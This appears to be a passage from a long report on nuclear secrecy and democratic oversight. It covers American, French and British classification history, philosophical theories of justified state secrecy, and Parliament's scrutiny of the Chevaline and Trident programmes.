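The split vote suggests that even experts with the same evidence can disagree about whether a method is too dangerous to publish. The board also took up the question very late, after the experiments were over and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. But its proposal met a standard that few nuclear secrets have had to meet. The board had said which kind of detail it wanted to withhold, what harm it feared and who would still need the information. The secret's existence was public, so opponents could argue against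 it, and the board could change its mind when the facts changed.

### Why officials hide too much

Van Buuren, drawing on the political scientist Thomas Fraise, explains that there is no clear way to tell whether nuclear secrecy has achieved its aims, which makes officials prone to apply it too widely. If a government classifies a thousand documents and no new country builds a bomb in the next ten years, the secrecy may have worked, or no country may have been trying, or every country that tried may have lacked uranium. If a country does build one, officials can conclude that they should have hidden more, so they can justify keeping the documents secret either way.

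Officials also have an incentive to keep too much secret. Releasing a harmful fact may end an official's career, while withholding a harmless one will probably have no consequences for them. Deterrence adds to the secrecy, because any hint of a government's priorities might help an enemy guess what it would do. India first kept its nuclear programme secret to escape American scrutiny. According to van Buuren, it now guards the survivability of its arsenal so zealously that it hides even the costs of nuclear energy programmes.

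If nobody can say how much secrecy is enough, outsiders cannot easily tell when an official is using it for something else. The executive decides what to classify, and high costs and accidents would embarrass it. Van Buuren cites research showing that the United States, the most open of the nuclear states, greatly understated the cost of its arsenal, denied accidents and distorted their histories to appear infallible. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The public knew about the crash. In 1969 a government weapons engineer concluded that a single low-voltage switch in one of the bombs had prevented a catastrophe, but the public did not see his memo until 2013. Details of the switch might have helped a saboteur, but the conclusion that the bomb had nearly exploded would mainly have helped the people who lived under the bombers'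 routes.

*How to hide a cloud?*, a study of French nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1957 and 1974, separates the "strategic secrets" of the French arsenal from "dark secrets", in this case measurements of radioactivity. The French authorities guarded both around the same test sites. The strategic secrets were impossible to keep, since a nuclear explosion in the open air is hard to conceal from other governments. The authorities had more success concealing the measurements, and this hid the extent of the contamination.

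A government may also say that it is deceiving an enemy when it is deceiving only its own citizens. According to *Unfit for purpose*, a reassessment of French nuclear policy before 1974, the first generation of French nuclear forces lacked technical credibility, and several French officials knew this, as did France's allies and adversaries. Hiding a weapon's faults from an enemy is a good reason for secrecy only if the enemy doesn't already know about them.

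Most overclassification may well come from caution and habit, and the evidence above doesn't show that embarrassment is the usual motive. Whatever the motive, an overseer should demand separate justifications for hiding technical details, costs and accidents, rather than accept one justification for keeping everything nuclear secret.

### How American nuclear secrecy grew

American nuclear secrecy began with scientists. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who feared a German bomb, asked colleagues not to publish their findings on nuclear chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. The following year American physicists set up a committee to which editors could send sensitive papers, and publication on fission largely stopped. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the papers had stopped and wrote to Stalin that the Americans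 must be working on a bomb.

This early arrangement was voluntary and aimed at a specific enemy. The army's wartime system was compulsory, but it was also a response to war. Falcone, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, stresses that the American state had almost no framework for secrecy before the 1940s and improvised one. People inside and outside the government contested it from the start.

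Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the government made its first major disclosure about the project, an official account by the physicist Henry Smyth. The report covered basic physics and administrative decisions. Wellerstein argues that focusing attention on these subjects helped protect the technical secrets, which lay in chemistry, metallurgy and engineering. The report gave citizens a good deal to discuss, but officials still decided what the discussion would be about. Soviet scientists also read it, in Russian.

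The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then made an emergency measure permanent. It transferred the programme from the army to a civilian commission and created a legal category called Restricted Data. This covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material and using that material for power, except what the commission decided it could safely release. Anyone who passed on such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

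Because of the exception at the end of that definition, Restricted Data is secret until an official decides to release it, whereas under ordinary classification information is open until an official decides to restrict it. Critics and officials call Restricted Data "born secret", although the phrase does not appear in the Act. The rule does not limit where the information comes from, so a physicist with no government job could in principle create Restricted Data by having an idea at home. As van Buuren points out, the category could include information from unclassified sources, which made it impossible to know what fell under it.

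The argument for such a rule was serious in 1946. Only the United States had the bomb, nobody yet knew which facts mattered most, and a discovery could spread before an official had time to classify it. D'Agostino describes the underlying belief as the view that a threat as singular as the bomb needs its own legal construction. But the rule contained no criterion for deciding when the danger had passed. The category remained even after the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and ended the monopoly the law was meant to protect.

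Secrecy soon kept information from the people Congress had chosen to oversee the atomic programme. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for the secrets of the stockpile, which they had a legal right to know. George Marshall, the Secretary of Defense, refused because he feared for the nation's security, although the members had top-secret clearances and were not the enemy he feared. The members knew more than they admitted.

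The born-secret rule was tested in court in 1979, when the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, the journalist who wrote it, had no security clearance. He had read encyclopedias and other published material, interviewed scientists and toured weapons plants with the government's permission. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data whatever its sources, and that Morland had brought together ideas that nobody had published in one place. Judge Robert Warren issued an injunction in March, reasoning that wrongly silencing a magazine would do less harm than wrongly helping to spread the hydrogen bomb.

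The government's position weakened over the next six months. A researcher working for the American Civil Liberties Union found weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials said they had declassified the reports by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, described the design in a letter to a senator. A Madison newspaper printed the letter in September, and the government dropped the case the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

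Because the government dropped the case, no higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. The case also doesn't prove that the information was harmless, since Morland's work in assembling it might have saved a foreign weapon designer some effort. Nobody has shown that the article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb, though a country that had used it would be unlikely to say so. The case shows that a determined amateur could get close enough to the secret to alarm the government. A foreign government with trained physicists could presumably do the same, and the injunction would have stopped only the American public from reading the result.

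American secrecy loosened after the Cold War. In 1993 Hazel O'Leary, the Secretary of Energy, began an Openness Initiative that disclosed more than 200 previously unannounced nuclear tests. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) describes the early 1990s as a reckoning with "darker secrets", including radiation experiments on people. Aftergood, reviewing Wellerstein's book, agrees that the initiative had a limited lasting effect. O'Leary changed many individual decisions but not the legal default. Her successors could not take back what she had released, but they behaved more like her predecessors.

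### Whether other democracies did the same

Fraise's comparison of the United States, Britain, France and Sweden suggests that the American history is not unique. As van Buuren reports it, the three European countries formed similarly far-reaching secrecy regimes because of the security implications of a nuclear programme, American diplomatic pressure and their own political choices. Governments kept the decision to pursue a weapon secret from voters, along with its costs, risks and achievements. Fraise calls such countries "restricted" democracies, because democratic processes don't extend to one part of what the state does.

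Sweden is the most revealing of the four because it gave up its programme without building a bomb, so the secrecy cannot have depended on having an arsenal to protect. But the four countries are not independent cases. Britain had worked on the Manhattan Project, and the United States pressed its partners to adopt strict rules, so the similarity may come more from American influence than from the technology. Stockholm University's *Kärnvapenssekretess och den globala kärnvapensordningen, 1945–1974*, the announcement of a talk on the same four countries, likewise attributes their domestic rules partly to the constraints of the international system.

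Fraise's *Nuclearization and de-democratization*, published in the European Journal of International Relations in 2025, covers France from 1945 to 1974. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, links the article to its parent project's wider finding that acquiring nuclear weapons affects democracy by creating obstacles to accountability. France fits that description well, since it developed its weapon in secret until 1958 and nuclear secrecy has persisted there (Journe, 2011). "De-democratization" is a stronger claim than "secrecy", however, because it implies that citizens lost some control they once had. That loss is harder to demonstrate where the public never had much say in military research.

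Wellerstein's own work supports the view that governments had a choice. His dissertation abstract, published by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) in 2009, describes ideas about the effectiveness of secrecy as historically contingent, not determined by technology. Physics may explain why a government wants to hide a warhead design, but not why one government publishes the size of its arsenal and another refuses.

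### How much is secret, and for how long

American nuclear documents take an average of 57 years to be declassified, according to a figure that van Buuren takes from the historian Matthew Connelly's 2023 book. At that rate, a memo from 1969 would open in 2026, when most of the people responsible for it would be dead. The average can include only documents that have already been declassified, so it may understate the delay. It also necessarily reflects the habits of earlier decades better than today's. And it doesn't distinguish between kinds of document, though a long delay may be right for a warhead design and indefensible for a budget.

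Estimates of how much the United States overclassifies are high but rough. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon official responsible for security, told a House subcommittee that perhaps half of classified material was overclassified. William Leonard, who oversaw classification across the executive branch, thought the share might be even larger. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, said that three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified. These estimates were impressions rather than counts from a random sample. They also combine documents that should have been public with documents classified at too high a level, and they concern national security in general. Still, all three people had seen the documents, and the two officials had no obvious reason to exaggerate the failings of their own system.

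Warhead counts allow a more direct comparison, because every nuclear state must decide whether to publish its own. In 2025 only the United States and France had disclosed the size of their stockpiles, according to MR Online's *French nuclear weapons 2025* (2025), which reproduces a survey by researchers who track nuclear arsenals. Britain stopped publishing its number of operational warheads in 2021, when it also raised the ceiling on its stockpile. The American government has published its total in some years since 2010 and withheld it in others, so the decision seems to depend at least partly on who is in office.

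In Truthout's *As Tensions Rise Globally Experts Call for More Nuclear Transparency*, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, which estimates the size of nuclear arsenals, said that Russia reveals few concrete figures, China has become somewhat less secretive, Israel is a "black box", and North Korea boasts loudly to attract attention and create fear. France's position may also change. *The Europeanization of Deterrence* (Tabatabai and Drennan, 2026) reports that in March 2026 President Macron announced an increase in France's nuclear capabilities, so the country's disclosures up to 2025 are no longer a safe guide to its arsenal.

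France and the United States published their warhead totals without any obvious loss of deterrence, which weakens the claim that such totals must be secret. A state with a very small arsenal could reply that it has more to lose from publishing, since an enemy that knew the exact number might think it could destroy every warhead. But Korda warns that when a government is vague about its weapons, its rivals may assume the worst and build more of their own, leaving the country facing a larger threat.

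### Signs that a secret has outgrown its reason

An overseer can rarely prove that a secret is unnecessary, but some signs justify asking the holder to defend it again. The easiest to spot is that the information is already public. The Dutch government has long declined to confirm that American nuclear bombs are stored at Volkel air base, although the former prime minister Ruud Lubbers said in 2013 that there were 22 of them. *Stabilizing Extended Deterrence* (2026), a conference paper on the Netherlands, traces how secrecy has deflected criticism of the country's part in NATO's nuclear policy. A government can have a reason not to confirm what everyone believes, since an official statement may oblige an ally or an enemy to react. But that reason is diplomatic, and a minister who relies on it should not present it as protection against attack.

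Protecting outdated secrets also takes time away from protecting those that still matter. Until 2016 the Pentagon classified the fact that a retired weapon had once been at a closed site in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Secrecy Policy Relaxed, a Bit* (2016) explains that reviewers kept finding this fact in old records, which delayed the release of whole documents.

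A missing expiry date is another warning sign. Most American classified documents come up for automatic declassification after 25 years, with exceptions, but Restricted Data does not. A 2008 French law permanently closes archives that could help someone design, build, use or locate a weapon of mass destruction. According to the survey on MR Online, the authorities have applied it so broadly that it hinders researchers and journalists. Defenders of these rules are right that a workable design from 1950 would still be dangerous. That justifies keeping the design secret after each review, but not skipping the reviews or withholding what the bomb cost in 1950.

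The last sign is that the holder of the secret cannot state the harm that disclosure would do. A full explanation might reveal the secret, but an official can usually say what kind of person would benefit from disclosure and what it would newly allow that person to do. The biosecurity board did this in 2011 without publishing any of the mutations. Van Buuren thinks that if governments specified their proliferation concerns as precisely, they could lift the far-reaching limits on everything except technical information. An official who can say only "national security", even in private to a cleared overseer, either has not worked out the reason or does not want to give it.

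## Who authorised the secret, and whether that is enough

An official can have a good reason to keep a secret but no right to do so. In a democracy, that right has to come from the citizens in some way, but people cannot easily agree to something they haven't been told about. Theories of justified secrecy differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

We can test them all with one example. Suppose an elected government is developing a new weapon, and an enemy who learned how it worked could copy it or defend against it. The government could announce the programme and say what it costs and why the design is secret. Or it could hide the programme and pay for it under a misleading line in the budget, as the United States did with the atomic bomb.

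### What citizens are entitled to know

The phrase "the people's right to know" comes from debates about press freedom after the Second World War, and it helped bring about the American Freedom of Information Act. Some of its advocates meant it to cover all the information a government holds. In *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, the Leiden philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska (2018) examines two arguments for the right. The first is that it is a human right, because people need information to run their own lives. The second is that it is a right of citizenship, because officials are the citizens' agents and citizens must be able to find out what their agents are doing.

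She accepts both arguments but denies that either supports a right to know everything. People disagree about which information they need, so somebody has to decide, and in a democracy the legislature usually does so by passing an information law with exemptions. She cites a 2013 judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights upheld a Belgrade organisation's claim to information held by the Serbian intelligence agency. Serbia's own information commissioner had already ordered the agency to release it, and the court objected to the agency's "obstinate reluctance" to comply. She infers that national law specifies what the human right covers. If so, a government that wanted to hide more could write wider exemptions, although its commissioner and courts could still enforce whatever disclosure the law required.

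Other writers argue that the state has a right to privacy. The legal scholar Andrew Murray revives Alan Westin's 1967 argument that officials need some relief from public scrutiny while they work out a policy. British ministers relied on a similar idea when they refused to release the minutes of Cabinet meetings in March 2003 about military action in Iraq. Mokrosinska's second article, *Why states have no right to privacy* (2018), accepts that clubs and companies may have privacy, but denies that a government can have it against its own citizens. To call something private is to say that it is nobody else's business. A stockbroker who has lost a client's savings cannot tell the client that the investments were a private matter, and a government cannot say this to its citizens about a weapon bought with their money.

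Secrecy does not make a matter private. In *Secrets*, a standard work on the ethics of concealment, the philosopher Sissela Bok points out that a private garden need not be a secret garden. The reverse also holds, since a weapon design may be secret and still be very much the public's business. Citizens who accept that they may not see the design can still demand to know why.

### Announcing that there is a secret

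The American political theorist Dennis Thompson begins with policies that fail if they are public. For example, the police cannot infiltrate a gang after announcing where they will place their agents. According to Mokrosinska's summary of his article *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), citizens can neither consent to a hidden policy nor hold anyone to account for it. Thompson's remedy is "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy". The government keeps the details secret but tells the public that it is doing so, why, and by what procedure. Citizens can then debate whether details of this kind should be secret.

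The announced weapons programme passes this test, but the hidden one does not. When a programme is announced, voters who think the country does not need the weapon can say so, and an opposition party can promise to cancel it.

Thompson's proposal has the merit of opening to debate whether the secrecy is necessary, which is the judgement officials most often make alone. The mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 rested on assumptions about how much danger the public faced and how much privacy people would give up to reduce that danger. Reasonable people disagree about both, and could have debated them without learning how the agency intercepted communications.

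It is hard to decide how much detail the announcement should give. Thompson admits that people who judge a policy in general terms may miss what is controversial about a particular case. Voters might approve of "secret research on advanced weapons" and be appalled to learn that the weapon was biological. A more precise description would make their consent more meaningful, but it would also reveal more to the enemy. Sometimes the programme's existence is the most valuable fact, as Flerov's 1942 letter to Stalin showed. A defender of Thompson could answer that a legislature might pass a law in advance to set when a government may run a hidden programme and for how long. The public would then have debated hidden programmes in general, but outsiders would not know when the government was using the law.

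Announcing a secret programme also does not by itself limit what can be kept secret about it. The approach associated with Bok requires a stated aim, a limit and a way to prevent abuse. For the announced programme, the aim might be to stop a rival from copying the guidance system. The secrecy would then not cover the programme's accidents and overspending, and it would end once the rival had an equivalent system. To prevent abuse, the programme's director could at least not be the only person deciding what to withhold. By this standard, Restricted Data has a clear aim but no proper limit.

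### Why Sagar falls back on leaks

Somebody has to check that officials keep to whatever limits they announce. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar argues that a committee cannot judge a secret programme without seeing the secret, but once it has seen the secret it has to keep it, so the public must trust the committee as blindly as it would otherwise have trusted the government. The committee's members may be lazy or too close to the officials they question, but voters would have no way to tell, and a second committee set up to watch the first would raise the same problem.

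Sagar therefore falls back on unauthorised disclosure. An engineer in the weapons programme who learns that its managers are faking safety tests can tell a reporter, and this can expose the fraud even when every official overseer has failed. The risk of a leak may also restrain the managers, who cannot be sure which of their staff would talk. Leaks are the only check in any of these theories that could reveal a hidden programme while it is still running.

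But leaks have an accountability problem similar to that of the secrecy they expose. Nobody elected the engineer or the newspaper's editor, and readers cannot question an anonymous source. The engineer may have seen only part of the programme, or may want to damage a rival. Readers usually can't tell whether a leak is complete, and if it reveals the design, nobody can make it secret again. Sagar would like leakers to disclose no more than necessary and to identify themselves, but those who do so risk dismissal or prison. The law offers them limited protection. In *Necessary but Illegitimate*, Mokrosinska (2022) notes that an American president may exempt posts from the Whistleblower Protection Act when he finds it "necessary and warranted by conditions of good administration".

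Even a careful, honest leak is no substitute for authorisation, because informing citizens about a hidden programme does not show that they ever agreed to it.

### Whether the right to rule includes a right to classify

Thompson and Sagar both treat the public's ignorance as a defect that somebody has to repair. In her article on state privacy, Mokrosinska argues that for shallow secrets, ignorance of the details does not undermine a government's authority at all. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

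1. A democratic decision binds citizens because of where it comes from, not because of what it says. People who think a tax is foolish still have to pay it if an elected legislature has passed it. Philosophers call this content-independent authority.
2. What citizens authorise is therefore a power to make decisions within certain limits. They do not authorise each decision separately.
3. If citizens need not assess a decision for it to bind them, they need not know its details either.
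4. A policy can therefore have authority when citizens do not know its details, even if they don't know them because the government is hiding them.
5. The right to rule therefore includes a right to classify, and citizens have a duty not to seek or reveal what the government has properly classified.

A secret policy has no authority if it breaks the limits in the second step. Some of these limits are substantive, such as equality, justice and respect for citizens' privacy. Others are procedural, such as citizens' rules on which policy areas may be secret and under what conditions.

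One objection is that an order cannot guide anyone if nobody hears it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz holds that whatever cannot communicate with people cannot have authority over them. Mokrosinska replies that many government decisions are not addressed to the general public. The specifications of a new weapon, for example, are instructions to engineers, who know them.

A more serious objection is that secrecy removes the accountability on which the right to rule depends. If a secret policy has authority only while it stays within its limits, somebody has to check that it does, and citizens cannot. She accepts that this objection would defeat her argument if it had no answer, and replies that governments can publish papers once they are no longer sensitive and show current ones to a committee. She concedes that delayed publication usually comes too late to stop anything, and that committees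 depend on the secret-holder being willing to inform them.

That reply makes the right to classify depend on oversight working, so the argument cannot reassure anyone who doubts that it does. The third step also has a problem. Citizens may not need to approve of a tax law for it to bind them, but they can read it and see whether it treats one group unfairly. Somebody has to know a policy's content to tell whether it is within its limits, and the argument shows at most that this need not be every citizen.

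The duty not to seek secrets is also hard to accept in full. Howard Morland would arguably have breached it just by asking questions for his article on the hydrogen bomb. If journalists observed the duty strictly, officials could classify their own failures with little risk of exposure. The duty lapses when a secret is outside the limits, but journalists often have to learn the secret to know whether it is.

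Her defence does not cover deep secrets. People who see a "classified" stamp know to keep away, but nobody can be guided by a restriction they do not know about, or demand an account of it. A weapons programme can therefore have democratic authority only if its existence is announced, and she counts the Manhattan Project among the hidden ones. In practice this brings her close to Thompson, because she thinks that accountability requires publicity about a secret, even though consent does not.

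Thompson's problem of description arises here too. For Mokrosinska, a secret is shallow if, for example, citizens know that the intelligence services collect information on terrorist suspects but don't know what the information is. Most Americans in 1943 could have guessed that the army was doing some secret weapons research. If that were enough, the atomic bomb would also have been a shallow secret, so an overseer has to ask for something more specific than an admission that the armed forces have secrets.

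### Whether necessity is enough

Gabriel Schoenfeld defends the secret Manhattan Project in *Necessary Secrets* (2010), calling self-preservation "the most fundamental business of democratic governance". A democracy that its enemies have destroyed cannot hold anyone to account, so if the project was necessary for the country's survival, its benefits outweighed the harm its secrecy did to democracy. The argument is strongest for 1942, when nobody in Washington could rule out a German bomb. It weakens as the threat fades, and the bomb remained secret for three months after Germany surrendered.

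Mokrosinska denies that necessity can give a government the authority to keep a secret. Her 2022 article sets out the argument in full, and her short essay *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, restates it. Most people who appeal to necessity think that officials must respect citizens' right to hold them to account until the danger passes some threshold, after which security takes priority.

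She objects that officials will keep lowering the threshold. Suppose the law allows a hidden weapons programme only when an enemy is about to acquire a weapon that could destroy the country. Then an unforeseen threat appears, such as an enemy that might acquire such a weapon within ten years. Officials say the old threshold was too high for this danger and lower it, and the next threat gives them a reason to lower it again. The legal scholar Mark Tushnet makes the same point about emergency laws. However carefully a legislature lists the emergencies that suspend the ordinary rules, a government can always claim that a new emergency is pressing enough to override the list.

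There is some evidence that governments behave like this. British ministers blocked the release of the Iraq minutes with a veto meant for exceptional cases. The Information Commissioner warned that the most significant Cabinet discussions would always count as exceptional, so none would be released for 30 years. After the 2015 attack on the Bataclan theatre in Paris, the French government used its emergency powers to ban protests at a climate summit and put climate activists under house arrest. Polish leaders treated silence about secret CIA prisons on their territory as a matter of national security, although they had taken part because they wanted American protection against Russia, not because of any terrorist threat to Poland.

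These cases show that thresholds can slip, but hardly that they must. A law can make an emergency power expire or require a vote to renew it, and some governments do give such powers up. Mokrosinska also takes much of her reasoning from Alon Harel and Assaf Sharon's work on torture. They argue that a decent official should not even consider torture as an option, and that a rule permitting it in extreme cases would corrupt the official's thinking. Withholding a document isn't comparable to torture, and Mokrosinska herself thinks governments may withhold documents routinely. The comparison works better for a hidden programme, because citizens can't object to any part of it.

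She argues that necessity does not make a secret legitimate, though a necessary secret may be legitimate for other reasons. An announced programme, for example, might have authority because the proper officials approved it within their limits. For a hidden programme that averts a disaster, she borrows the political philosopher David Owen's distinction between justifying an act and vindicating it. Justifying an act means giving reasons for it that hold independently and in advance, while vindicating it means finding afterwards that, all things considered, the community has no reason to regret it. The act remains wrong even though it succeeded, but people are glad that somebody did it.

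On Schoenfeld's view, an official who hides a weapons programme has done nothing improper if the threat was real. On the other view, the official has exceeded the state's authority and has to hope for forgiveness. The difference matters most for later programmes. If necessity justified the first hidden programme, that sets a precedent for a second, but forgiving the first sets no precedent because each programme has to be judged separately once it is over.

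Vindication comes too late to help an official who must decide today, or an overseer who wants to stop a bad programme before it does harm. It may also reward luck, since a reckless programme that ends well leaves less to regret than a careful one that fails. A secret that never comes out is never judged. It also matters who judges. Americans in 1946 might have decided that they did not regret the secrecy around the bomb, but the people of Hiroshima had no part in that decision. Blog of the APA leaves the procedure open. Courts might spare the officials punishment, or the public might judge them, but in either case the officials would have to admit what they had done.

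### A right to an explanation afterwards

Another proposal would give citizens a claim to that admission. *Liberty, Secrecy, and the Right of Assessment* (Santoro and Kumar, 2024) argues that people who have a right are also entitled to know what might interfere with it. If officials conceal that land is polluted, the people who live there are still free to stay or leave, but they can't decide whether to run the risk. Full openness would be ideal, but where security rules it out, people keep a "right of assessment", which obliges the government to explain afterwards how and why it interfered with their rights. The government may have good reason to delay the explanation, but it must eventually give one.

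For the weapons programme, this right would belong most clearly to people whom the secrecy had exposed to danger, such as factory workers or families living near a test site. It would have given residents near the French nuclear tests a claim to the radioactivity measurements that the authorities hid. The right also applies to a hidden programme, so it is harder to avoid than Thompson's requirement.

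The right to an explanation is less useful against a secret that harms nobody's rights in particular. Santoro and Kumar confine their argument to national security, especially intelligence, where the typical victim is under surveillance or on a no-fly list. A taxpayer who thinks a secret weapon is a mistake has lost a say in the matter, which is harder to describe as interference with a personal right. They do argue, however, that everyone living under the same laws has an interest in how the government treats each person. The right also does little good without a deadline, because a claimant who has to wait decades may die first. And victims cannot claim an explanation of an interference they do not know about, so somebody else would have to start the process.

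### What each view would require

An overseer looking at an actual secret could ask for different things, depending on which of these theories seems right:

- Thompson would require a public statement of what kind of information the government is hiding, why, and who decided, early enough for voters or legislators to reject the policy.
- On Bok's approach the secret would need a written aim, a boundary that follows from the aim, and somebody with the power to act if officials cross it.
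- Sagar's argument implies that the law should leave some room for insiders to expose serious wrongdoing, because formal oversight will sometimes fail without anyone noticing.
- Mokrosinska would ask whether the officials had legal power to classify, whether they stayed within limits that citizens had set, and whether a working overseer could check. The word "necessary" on the order would add nothing.
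- Schoenfeld would require a real threat to the nation's survival and a secret that helps to avert it.
- Santoro and Kumar would require a record of the reasons, which the people affected could eventually examine and challenge.

Most of these demands are compatible, and an announced programme could meet all of them except perhaps Schoenfeld's, which many useful weapons would fail. Only Schoenfeld's test would clearly allow a hidden programme in advance, and it is the one outsiders are least able to apply, because the evidence of the threat is usually secret too. An elected leader's signature is therefore weak authorisation for a secret unless citizens or their representatives had set the terms on which that leader could sign.

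All of these theories concern elected governments. They assume that the public gave the holder of the secret its power and can take that power back. A company that develops a dangerous technology has no such mandate, so it cannot derive a right to classify from a right to rule. It may have a better claim to privacy than a government does, since Mokrosinska denies a group privacy only against those to whom it is accountable. But it is disputed whether a company with a dangerous capability is accountable to the public.

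## Whether legislatures, auditors and courts can see and act

Most theories of justified secrecy require someone who can examine the secret activity and stop it if necessary. Nuclear weapons programs have tested such overseers for eighty years. Some overseers learned of a project only after the government had spent most of the money. Others knew nearly everything and used their knowledge to demand more weapons.

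### Chevaline

Britain put its Polaris missiles to sea in 1968, each carrying three warheads. The warheads came down close together, so one interceptor with a large nuclear charge might destroy all three, and the Soviet Union was building such interceptors around Moscow. Under Chevaline, the British remedy, engineers hardened two of the warheads and replaced the third with decoys, so that the defenders would face more apparent targets than they had interceptors.

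Work on the project began in 1972 under a Conservative government. Harold Wilson's Labour government reviewed it after taking office in 1974 and began full development in January 1975, although Wilson had promised no new generation of nuclear weapons. His successor, James Callaghan, continued the project, which only a few ministers knew about.

Britain had started its first atomic bomb in much the same way. According to a timeline from the British Academy, two senior ministers, Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, argued in October 1946 that the country could not afford the £30–40 million needed for a uranium plant. In January 1947 Clement Attlee and five other ministers authorised work on the bomb in the utmost secrecy. Whatever Attlee's reasons, the group did not include Dalton or Cripps.

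Parliament paid for Chevaline, an upgrade to Britain's Polaris missiles, every year without knowing it. A defence minister later told the House of Lords that the money came under Vote 2 of the defence estimates, according to Hansard (1980), the official record of Parliament. In December 1976, a Member of Parliament asked how Britain would keep a viable weapon once the Americans had retired their own Polaris submarines. The minister who replied mentioned spare parts and the sales agreement with the United States, but not the upgrade (Hansard, 1976).

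The secret became slightly shallower in June 1979, when Francis Pym, the new Conservative defence secretary, referred to a "programme to modernise the present Polaris force" (Hansard, 1979). An attentive MP could have asked what the programme was. That December, an MP complained in a debate that the Commons had had "minimal input" into nuclear decisions (Hansard, 1979).

Pym disclosed Chevaline on 24 January 1980, opening a debate that he said was the first on the subject in the House for 15 years (Hansard, 1980). A week later, he confirmed in a written answer that the total cost would be about £1,000 million, and added that development was nearly complete and spending was past its peak (Hansard, 1980). He refused to give yearly figures because they would indicate the project's timetable. Parliament therefore learned of Chevaline too late to save much by cancelling it.

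The Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that checks how the government spends public money, then investigated. Robert Sheldon, who became its chairman in 1983, summarised its report in a Commons speech (Hansard, 1984). In 1972 the government had expected Chevaline to cost £175 million. The latest estimate was £1,000 million, or £530 million at 1972 prices, and the system had become fully operational five years late. Sheldon was angrier about the secrecy than about the overrun. He called it unacceptable to spend such vast sums without accountability to Parliament, and said even members of the Cabinet had been completely unaware of the project.

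The cost rose nearly sixfold between the first and last figures, but most of that was inflation. At constant prices it roughly tripled. The £1,000 million is a rough total because, according to a written answer in Hansard, it combined money already spent with forecasts at September 1980 prices. The same answer raised the estimate slightly, to about £1,030 million. The system entered service in summer 1982, as a minister told the Commons (Hansard, 1983).

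Sheldon said his committee looks for three things in any spending: a measurable objective, checks on progress early enough to correct failures, and a comparison of the result with the objective. For Chevaline, Parliament could make only the final comparison. The committee also does not judge defence policy. While the choice was still open, nobody outside the small circle could ask whether Britain should buy something else. The navy had preferred Poseidon, a newer American missile, and some senior members of the development team later said Chevaline was neither the best choice nor, in hindsight, the cheapest. They also thought the real alternative had been nothing at all. An open debate might have led to that result, which Parliament was entitled to choose.

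The government had a fair case for hiding how the decoys worked, since they are useless if the enemy can tell them from warheads. It could also have argued that announcing an upgrade would reveal doubts about the existing missiles. But the Soviet Union knew its own defences, and neither argument explains why most of the Cabinet could not know. *Governing the Bomb* (Born, Gill and Hänggi, 2010), a comparison of eight nuclear-armed states, cites ten reasons for limiting public information on nuclear policy, listed by Michael Quinlan, a former senior official at the British defence ministry. They range from the risk of eroding deterrence to avoiding "awkward domestic political controversy". Labour was divided over nuclear weapons in the 1970s, so avoiding controversy probably mattered too.

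### The reporting rule and its exception

After Chevaline, the ministry began giving the Public Accounts Committee information on defence projects costing more than £100 million over their lifetimes. The committee could then ask the Comptroller and Auditor General, the official who audits government spending, to investigate further. The National Audit Act of 1983 made the Comptroller an officer of the Commons and let him examine value for money without waiting for the routine check of the accounts.

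The new rule had a large exception, because a memorandum attached to the committee's report on Chevaline said the national interest might sometimes require withholding a project from Parliament and even from the committee. MPs asked about this in February 1987, after the journalist Duncan Campbell had investigated Zircon, a planned spy satellite whose cost the government had hidden from Parliament. George Younger, then defence secretary, replied (Hansard, 1987) that if the ministry left a large project out of its confidential yearly statement, the auditor would expect to consult the committee's chairman about anything he would normally report to Parliament.

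Under this arrangement a single MP might know that something had gone wrong. The chairman could complain privately to ministers, and the threat of a public row might have some influence. But the chairman could not ask colleagues to vote against the project without telling them what it was.

Parliament received much more information about Trident, the successor to Polaris, though it still came late. In July 1980 the Ministry of Defence (1980) published a paper explaining why it had chosen the system, leaving out only a few factors it considered too sensitive. The following month an MP protested in a debate (Hansard, 1980) that the government had decided before Parliament could debate the choice and before the Commons defence committee had reported. The government had kept Parliament better informed, which is the first step of accountability, but had not let it influence the decision.

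Auditors later published a series of reports on Trident. The National Audit Office (2008) examined the main risks to delivering the next generation of submarines while Britain was still planning them and had not yet committed to building them. The Public Accounts Committee's *The United Kingdom's Future Nuclear Deterrent Capability* (2009) concluded that the ministry's cost estimates gave no accurate baseline for measuring progress. MPs could not make that criticism of Chevaline until most of the money had been spent.

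### Britain's present warhead programme

The improvement did not last. At a hearing of the Public Accounts Committee (2018), members had a new audit report on the whole nuclear enterprise, meaning the submarines, warheads and the organisations that support them. But the committee noted that auditors had last examined the enterprise ten years before that report, although it took 14 per cent of the defence budget.

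In April 2024 the committee called for a new select committee to examine sensitive spending, including the nuclear enterprise and the special forces. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sees secret material, but these areas are outside its remit. According to WiredGov's *New select committee proposed to provide scrutiny of highly confidential spending* (2024), the MPs reasoned from the government's performance elsewhere that some projects were probably failing and that Parliament could neither see nor influence them. The ministry replied, in a statement carried by The Press and Journal, that both areas require the highest discretion and are accountable to Parliament, and that it had recently outlined the full scale of its nuclear work.

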